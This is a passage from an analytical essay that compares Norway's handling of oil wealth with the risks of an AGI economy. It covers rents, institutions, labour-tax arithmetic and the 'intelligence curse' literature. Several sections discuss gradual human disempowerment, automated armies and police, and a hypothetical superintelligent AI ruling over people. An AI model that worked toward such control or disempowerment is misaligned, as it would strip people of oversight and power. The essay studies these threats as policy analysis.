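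The political harm may also fade as oil production declines. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, a study of 36 countries published by the Center for Global Development, finds that democracy scores were about nine percentage points above trend 15 years after production peaked. This supports the idea that oil revenue itself holds democracy back. The result does not contradict Masi and Ricciuti, because a country's oil production can keep rising for years after its discoveries start to decline.

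### How rents can wear down good institutions

*Testing the Neocon Agenda* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2007) gives a reason to doubt that Norway's early institutions are the lasting protection its defenders often take them for. In the paper's model, politicians want public money to buy votes and reward supporters, but citizens watch the government more closely when it taxes them heavily. Resource rents give politicians money without this added scrutiny.

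If resource rents make up a share r of national income, the tax rate on the rest of the economy that lets corrupt politicians steal the most is (1 − 2r)/(2 − 2r). This rate is 50% without resource rents, about 29% when rents are 30% of income, and zero when they are half. Total government revenue stays the same across this range, but citizens watch the government less, and the share of revenue that politicians can embezzle doubles.

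On this account, the danger arises when the state stops taxing its people. Norway kept some of the highest non-oil taxes in the OECD, which would have given Norwegians a reason to keep watching state spending. Collier and Hoeffler think Norway's politicians had little to gain from cutting taxes to avoid attention, because the country already had a tradition of scrutiny.

In a test of the argument using data from 1970 to 2001, elections combined with large rents slowed growth in developing countries, while checks and balances reduced the damage. Checks and balances were measured by the number of people or bodies able to block a government's decisions, separately from competitive elections. In a country with very competitive elections but no checks, each extra percentage point of GDP from rents lowered annual growth by about 0.23 points.

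Rents also weakened checks and balances. Collier and Hoeffler estimate that after 28 years, a country with average income and rents worth 30% of GDP would be at the 22nd percentile for checks and balances instead of the 34th, and at the 25th percentile for democracy instead of the 40th.

Collier and Hoeffler's finding that resource rents erode checks and balances is the best statistical evidence against relying on early institutions indefinitely, but it has two weaknesses. First, the number of observations falls from 758 to 96 as the time lag grows, and when they looked at changes in checks, they found significant erosion over periods of up to about 20 years but not over the longest period. Second, they estimated an average for all countries, which does not show whether rents erode strong checks as well as weak ones.

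In *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), Mehlum, Moene and Torvik suggest that countries with weak institutions suffer most from resource wealth. If resources also damage institutions, they argue, these countries face a "double resource curse". Norway's institutions could then have protected it from the start, but averages across countries can't confirm this.

### Whether there is a curse at all

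Much of the older evidence is based on dependence, the share of resources in an economy or its exports, rather than abundance, the amount a country has. Suppose two countries each export $1,000 worth of oil per person, but total income per person is $2,000 in one and $20,000 in the other. They are equally abundant in oil, but the first is ten times as dependent on it. By the first measure, a country whose other industries do badly will look rich in resources, even if the resources did not cause the failure.

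Mehlum, Moene and Torvik's study has this problem too, because its measure of "resource abundance" is really one of resource dependence. They control for initial income, which reduces the problem but can't account for every other reason a country had few other exports.

Brunnschweiler and Bulte instead used World Bank estimates of underground resource wealth. Cabrales and Hauk report that the resource curse disappeared under this measure and resources appeared to help growth. Torvik objects that these estimates are biased in the opposite direction, because well-run countries have had more time and better conditions to search for their minerals. Norway counts as resource-abundant partly because companies were willing to drill in the North Sea. He knows of no measure of abundance that is truly independent of how well a country is run.

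Studies that follow countries over time avoid some of these problems, but their results also conflict. Torvik cites Collier and Goderis, who found that commodity booms raised income at first but lowered it in the long run. Masi and Ricciuti list Alexeev and Conrad's *The Elusive Curse of Oil* among the papers that contradict the older findings.

Researchers similarly disagree about oil's effect on democracy. Haber and Menaldo examined changes within countries and found no evidence that oil leads to autocracy. Caselli and Tesei object that the study's measure of oil income depends partly on production, which political change can affect. Masi and Ricciuti point out that bad government tends to discourage exploration and production, which could hide some of the harm oil does.

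The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Caselli and Tesei also found no significant effect on average across all their countries, and found harm only when they looked at autocracies separately. A study can therefore correctly report no general curse even if oil makes some regimes much worse.

If there is no general resource curse, Norway is not much of an exception and its success needs less explaining. But Drago and Laine's analogy would also be weaker, because it depends on resource income doing harm in most places.

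### Comparisons within countries

Districts of one country share a constitution, national courts and a currency, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that make Norway and Congo hard to compare. Half of Nigeria's oil revenue goes to the governors of its 36 states, who can also levy local taxes. In 2006 the president's chief economic adviser told Collier that the more corrupt governors set lower tax rates. This is one official's observation, but it is what Collier and Hoeffler would expect if politicians keep taxes low to avoid scrutiny.

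Researchers have studied Brazil's municipalities more systematically. Caselli and Michaels, as described by Masi and Ricciuti, found that oil money did little to improve local public services or living standards, apparently because top municipal officials stole it or used it for patronage. Brollo and colleagues found that extra government revenue increased corruption, helped incumbents and attracted worse politicians. Their study was not specifically about natural resources, which suggests that other kinds of easy money can have similar effects.

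Brazil has been a democracy since the 1980s, so competitive elections did not prevent this. A country can remain democratic after a windfall, as Caselli and Tesei would predict, and its people may still receive little of the money.

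## Whether the lesson carries over to AGI

Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to having good institutions before the oil. One could respond that today's established democracies also have courts, elections and civil services in place before AGI arrives. If having good institutions beforehand protected Norway, then Denmark, Canada and Germany should be safe too, and the intelligence curse is mainly a danger to countries with bad governments.

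Drago and Laine accept part of this. In the solutions chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, they write that a stable, effective democracy "can override capital incentives and niche interest groups", but they also warn there that "institutional solutions alone won't be stable". Both statements can be true if democracies can resist the new incentives for a time but not indefinitely. The response from timing therefore works only if Norway's kind of protection would survive the differences between AGI and oil.

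### How many countries have Norway's protection

Drago and Laine's first reason for doubt is that few states are as well run as Norway and that freedom is declining. The decline has continued since they wrote. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that rights and liberties deteriorated in 54 countries and improved in 35, and that 21% of people live in free countries, down from 46% two decades ago.

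These figures suggest that fewer people now have the protection Norwegians had, but they aren't evidence that it fails where it still exists. The share of people living in "free" countries can also drop sharply when one very large country loses that rating. A country may not need to be as democratic as Norway to be protected, since Caselli and Tesei found no significant political harm from windfalls in a group that included quite imperfect democracies.

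A well-run country could also get no windfall at all. Norway's oil lay under its own continental shelf, and no company could take it elsewhere. Profits from AI are much easier to move. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how an AI company could place its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its foreign subsidiaries for using it, so that little profit appears in the countries where it sells. Those countries would lose income tax as their workers lost jobs, and would struggle to replace it. Denmark, for example, might then have to import AI after losing other industries, whereas Norway had oil to export.

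The United States is better placed because it is a democracy and hosts many of the leading companies. But Norway could bargain with oil companies because they needed access to its continental shelf. Carvalho expects the American government to come to depend on AI companies for both revenue and national security, which he thinks would give the companies a say over government spending.

### What oil leaves intact

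A more important difference between oil and AGI concerns the value of people's work. In an invented example, schooling one child costs the state 100 and raises that person's lifetime earnings by 400. If the state taxes the extra earnings at 40%, it gets back 160 and gains 60, ignoring the long wait for the money.

Now suppose the state finds oil worth 1,000 per person. Schooling still brings in 160 for every 100 spent, but the government needs the money less, so it can neglect schools if its rulers are lazy or fear educated citizens. Even if it abolishes income tax, it can bring the tax back later and collect a return on people's skills.

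If full automation lets machines do every job better and more cheaply than people, schooling adds almost nothing to earnings, and the state loses nearly all of the 100 it spends on the school. At a 40% tax rate, the school needs to raise earnings by at least 250 to break even, so it would stop paying for itself well before full automation.

The same problem affects the whole tax system. *Position*, the 2026 paper on taxing AI by the token, uses a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing labour:

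maximum labour tax revenue as a share of GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly taxes reduce taxable labour income. Suppose ε is 0.5. If workers receive 60% of income, the government can raise at most about 46% of GDP from labour. If they receive 10%, it can raise less than 10% of GDP.

Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a selfish and unstoppable ruler, if patient, will take only part of what its subjects produce, because taking more could leave it with less to take later. He applies this to a superintelligent AI ruling over people and finds it surprisingly reassuring. But the ruler holds back only because people make something it wants, and it would lose that reason if machines could make everything more cheaply.

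Norway's history is evidence that good institutions can cope when a government needs its people's taxes less. But Norway still taxes a working population, and nobody has yet seen how such institutions function when people's work is worth almost nothing.

The return on education might also fall before machines can do everything. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI deliberately seizing power. They expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that machines seem likely to have soon.

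Carvalho thinks this could reinforce itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode at first matched the median entrant in coding competitions, and its successor beat 85% of entrants. A pupil who hears this has less reason to learn to code. The next generation might therefore be worse at coding, and the same program could beat 95% of them without improving. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, schools could lose their financial justification while there is still plenty of work for people.

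### People who already bring in little revenue

Governments also spend money they don't expect to get back. Many retired and disabled people bring in little tax, yet democracies pay for their pensions and care, partly because these people vote. By the arithmetic of the schooling example, a hip replacement for an 85-year-old is almost a pure loss. Carvalho, who is far from optimistic about AI, considers the welfare state unaffordable but says it "cannot be dismantled". He asks readers to imagine the political consequences of ending Social Security, the American public pension.

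Mehlum, Moene and Torvik's explanation of why Norwegians got the oil money also depends on votes, not on the state's need for taxpayers. Their argument would be stronger in an automated economy. If almost all income went to a few owners of AI, nearly every voter would have a below-average income and would gain from taxing the owners to pay for public services.

Pensioners keep public support without working, which is the best reason to think Norway's success could carry over to AGI. But they are an easier case than a whole population without work. Most of them paid taxes for decades, and today's workers defend pensions because they expect to need them. Those workers can also strike or withhold their skills. If almost everyone lived on public money, more voters would want to protect it, but they would have no economic leverage if a government stopped listening to them.

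Carvalho argues that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because unrest threatened their safety and disrupted production. AI could remove their need for workers and much of their fear of revolt, leaving them little reason to keep sharing. His argument may explain why elites gave up power, but to take it back they would have to overcome courts, parties and elections that did not exist, or were much weaker, when they began to share it.

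### Soldiers and officials

Kulveit and colleagues explain how those defences might fail. Governments need people to fight, police the streets and run the administration, and those people can refuse orders, so even a dictator has to keep his security forces loyal. AI could do much of this work, whereas oil money can only pay for more people to do it. AI could also help a government stop protests before they grow.

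Elections might continue but matter less. Politicians would rely on AI for advice on choosing, writing and interpreting laws, and voters would find it harder to understand or challenge the results. A government that no longer depended on its citizens would also lose less by taking away their rights.

There is some evidence that AI helps governments suppress dissent. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues finding that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced it. China also exports the technology, especially to autocracies and weak democracies. This is a good reason to worry about countries whose institutions are already poor, but it is little evidence of whether a Norwegian government could use the same tools against its own voters.

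Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees that states will have less reason to serve citizens whose labour has no economic value, but disagrees about who ends up in control. He expects a few owners, executives and officials to gain power, and does not see why they would lose it too, unless AI systems fail to do what these people want. This distinction makes little difference to most citizens, because the outcome he considers more likely is close to the one Drago and Laine fear. A successful copy of Norway would have to prevent it.

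One of the paper's authors replied that formal power can become meaningless. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, although he no longer decides how it is spent. Another commenter objected that English kings were forced to give up their power. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II lost his throne. If this is the better reading of history, automating armies and police threatens democracy more than politicians' growing reliance on AI advice does, because automated forces would decide who wins an open conflict.

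### Whether it matters that AI does not run out

Drago and Laine also expect AI to be worse than oil because it will not run out. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they point out that oil states have a long-term reason to develop other industries, citing Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 programme. AI keeps improving, so a state that relies on it for revenue would have no such reason to invest in its people again.

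This is plausible, but a permanent income from AI would also reduce the need to save. Norway had to save much of its oil money because the oil will run out, while a country whose AI income lasted could share it out every year without leaving later generations poorer.

AI could also last forever without producing much rent, because rent requires scarcity. Carvalho considers this possibility in light of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose release in January 2025 suggested that rivals could match the leading American models at much lower cost. If AGI is cheap to build and run, AI companies will have little market power. But machines will still compete with human workers, and Carvalho expects people who already have capital and connections to benefit most.

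The analogy with oil is seriously limited because AI could destroy the value of people's work without giving any government a concentrated stream of profits to tax. Norway's experience is of little help in that case.

### Competition between states

Competition between states is another reason to think that institutions won't hold. *The Intelligence Curse* acknowledges in its chapter on the social contract that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia, but argues that incentives shape societies in the long run. The historian Ian Morris found that almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, while industrial societies needed educated workers and more freedom.

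Drago and Laine take another example from MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons from chariots, and it dominated everyone else. Iron let states arm much larger armies, and power then spread and inequality fell. An army of machines could reverse that change. Drago and Laine also fear that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income would fall behind less generous rivals.

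These examples support the claim that technology affects how societies treat people, but not the claim that it determines how they do, because Norway and Saudi Arabia both became rich from oil in the same industrial age and treat people differently. In the model by MacInnes and colleagues, a state has to be competitive enough to survive, but it can choose among the arrangements that allow this. If AI makes economies as productive as Drago and Laine think possible, a decent income for everyone might take only a small part of the output, though a country preparing for war might still decide that it could not spare that part.

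*The Intelligence Curse* proposes keeping people economically useful for as long as possible, for instance with AI tools that people direct and models that small businesses can adapt and control. It acknowledges that this is not an "infinitely durable fix". Later, it proposes that many people own parts of the AI economy, and it predicts that strong democratic institutions will matter more as human work loses value.

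This weakens their objection to relying on institutions. A share in an AI company is worth something only if the courts protect it, so their plan also depends on good government. They and Norway's admirers disagree partly about how long people can keep some economic power before they have to rely on institutions alone.

### How much time countries would have

In his January 2025 essay, Drago assumed that societies would be locked into the outcome one to five years after AI that surpasses people at most economic activity became widely available. He did not derive this estimate from anything. By April, he and Laine expected a more gradual transition, with "at least a few years" in which people could still contribute by working with AI.

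Norway had much longer than Drago's five years. It had practised with hydropower for about sixty years before it found oil, and it made the first net deposit in its oil fund 26 years after the discovery. If the five years had started with the discovery at Ekofisk, they would have ended at the end of 1974, more than 15 years before parliament passed the law creating the fund.

By 1974 Norway had already settled who would control the oil, but it took decades to learn how to save the money. A country preparing for AGI might therefore urgently need a legal claim on AI profits, and could work out the details of a fund later.

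Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI could force decisions much faster than human institutions can usually make them, and that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if work on them starts early. Davidson suggests leaving much of the work until later, because people will understand a gradual problem better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them. That seems risky because waiting works only if citizens can still remove a government that has begun to neglect them, and Collier and Hoeffler found that resource rents tend to erode the checks on governments. Drago and Laine want faster courts and legislatures because a government using AI might otherwise act before anyone could stop it.

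### Signs of a windfall and plans for sharing it

These writers' figures come from economies that still run mainly on human work. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American GDP at about 60%, and *Position* describes taxes on labour as governments' largest source of revenue. According to Drago, taxes on all companies, not just AI companies, brought in only 6.5% of American government revenue in 2022.

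A decline in labour's share of income would not prove that the intelligence curse had begun. Kulveit and colleagues say the share has been remarkably stable for over a century, but Carvalho cites research showing that it has fallen to its lowest level since the Great Depression. If Carvalho is right, much of the decline happened before AI could replace many workers.

AI investment has boomed. According to a 2026 White House report cited in *Position*, it raised American GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025. But companies spent this money in the hope of future profits. A windfall like Norway's would require profits well above costs and a government able to collect a large part of them. The same report gives estimates of AI's effect on global GDP from 1% to 45%, too wide a range for a government to plan its budget around.

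Drago and Laine nevertheless want governments to prepare. One of their proposals is a sovereign wealth fund that owns stakes in highly automated companies and must pay a fixed percentage directly to citizens. They also suggest a constitutional duty to meet people's basic needs. The proposed fund is quite close to the Norwegian model, despite their doubts about copying Norway. However, Norway spends its fund's money through the government budget rather than paying it directly to citizens.

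A public fund could make people too dependent on whoever controls it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that when governments hand out wealth from AI and no longer need their citizens' taxes, citizens lose influence over the state while the state gains influence over them. Davidson proposes giving people their own assets. The state would tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income without needing a new government decision each year.

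This would make it harder for a government to cut people off, but they would still depend on the government to enforce their property rights. The author who replied to Davidson added that investing in a whole economy is difficult while AI is transforming it. Another participant noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, three of the leading AI companies.

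The token tax in *Position* could raise money sooner. A 10% tax on $1 of tokens would bring in 10 cents. The company that supplies the computing power would check how many tokens the AI company had sold. Governments would collect the tax where people use AI, so countries without their own AI companies could benefit too.

But the tax would apply only to AI services sold to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that used AI to replace its accountants would pay no tax on the tokens it used. *Position* also proposes the tax for a period in which people are still the main consumers, so the tax is not a solution for the fully automated economy that worries Drago and Laine most.
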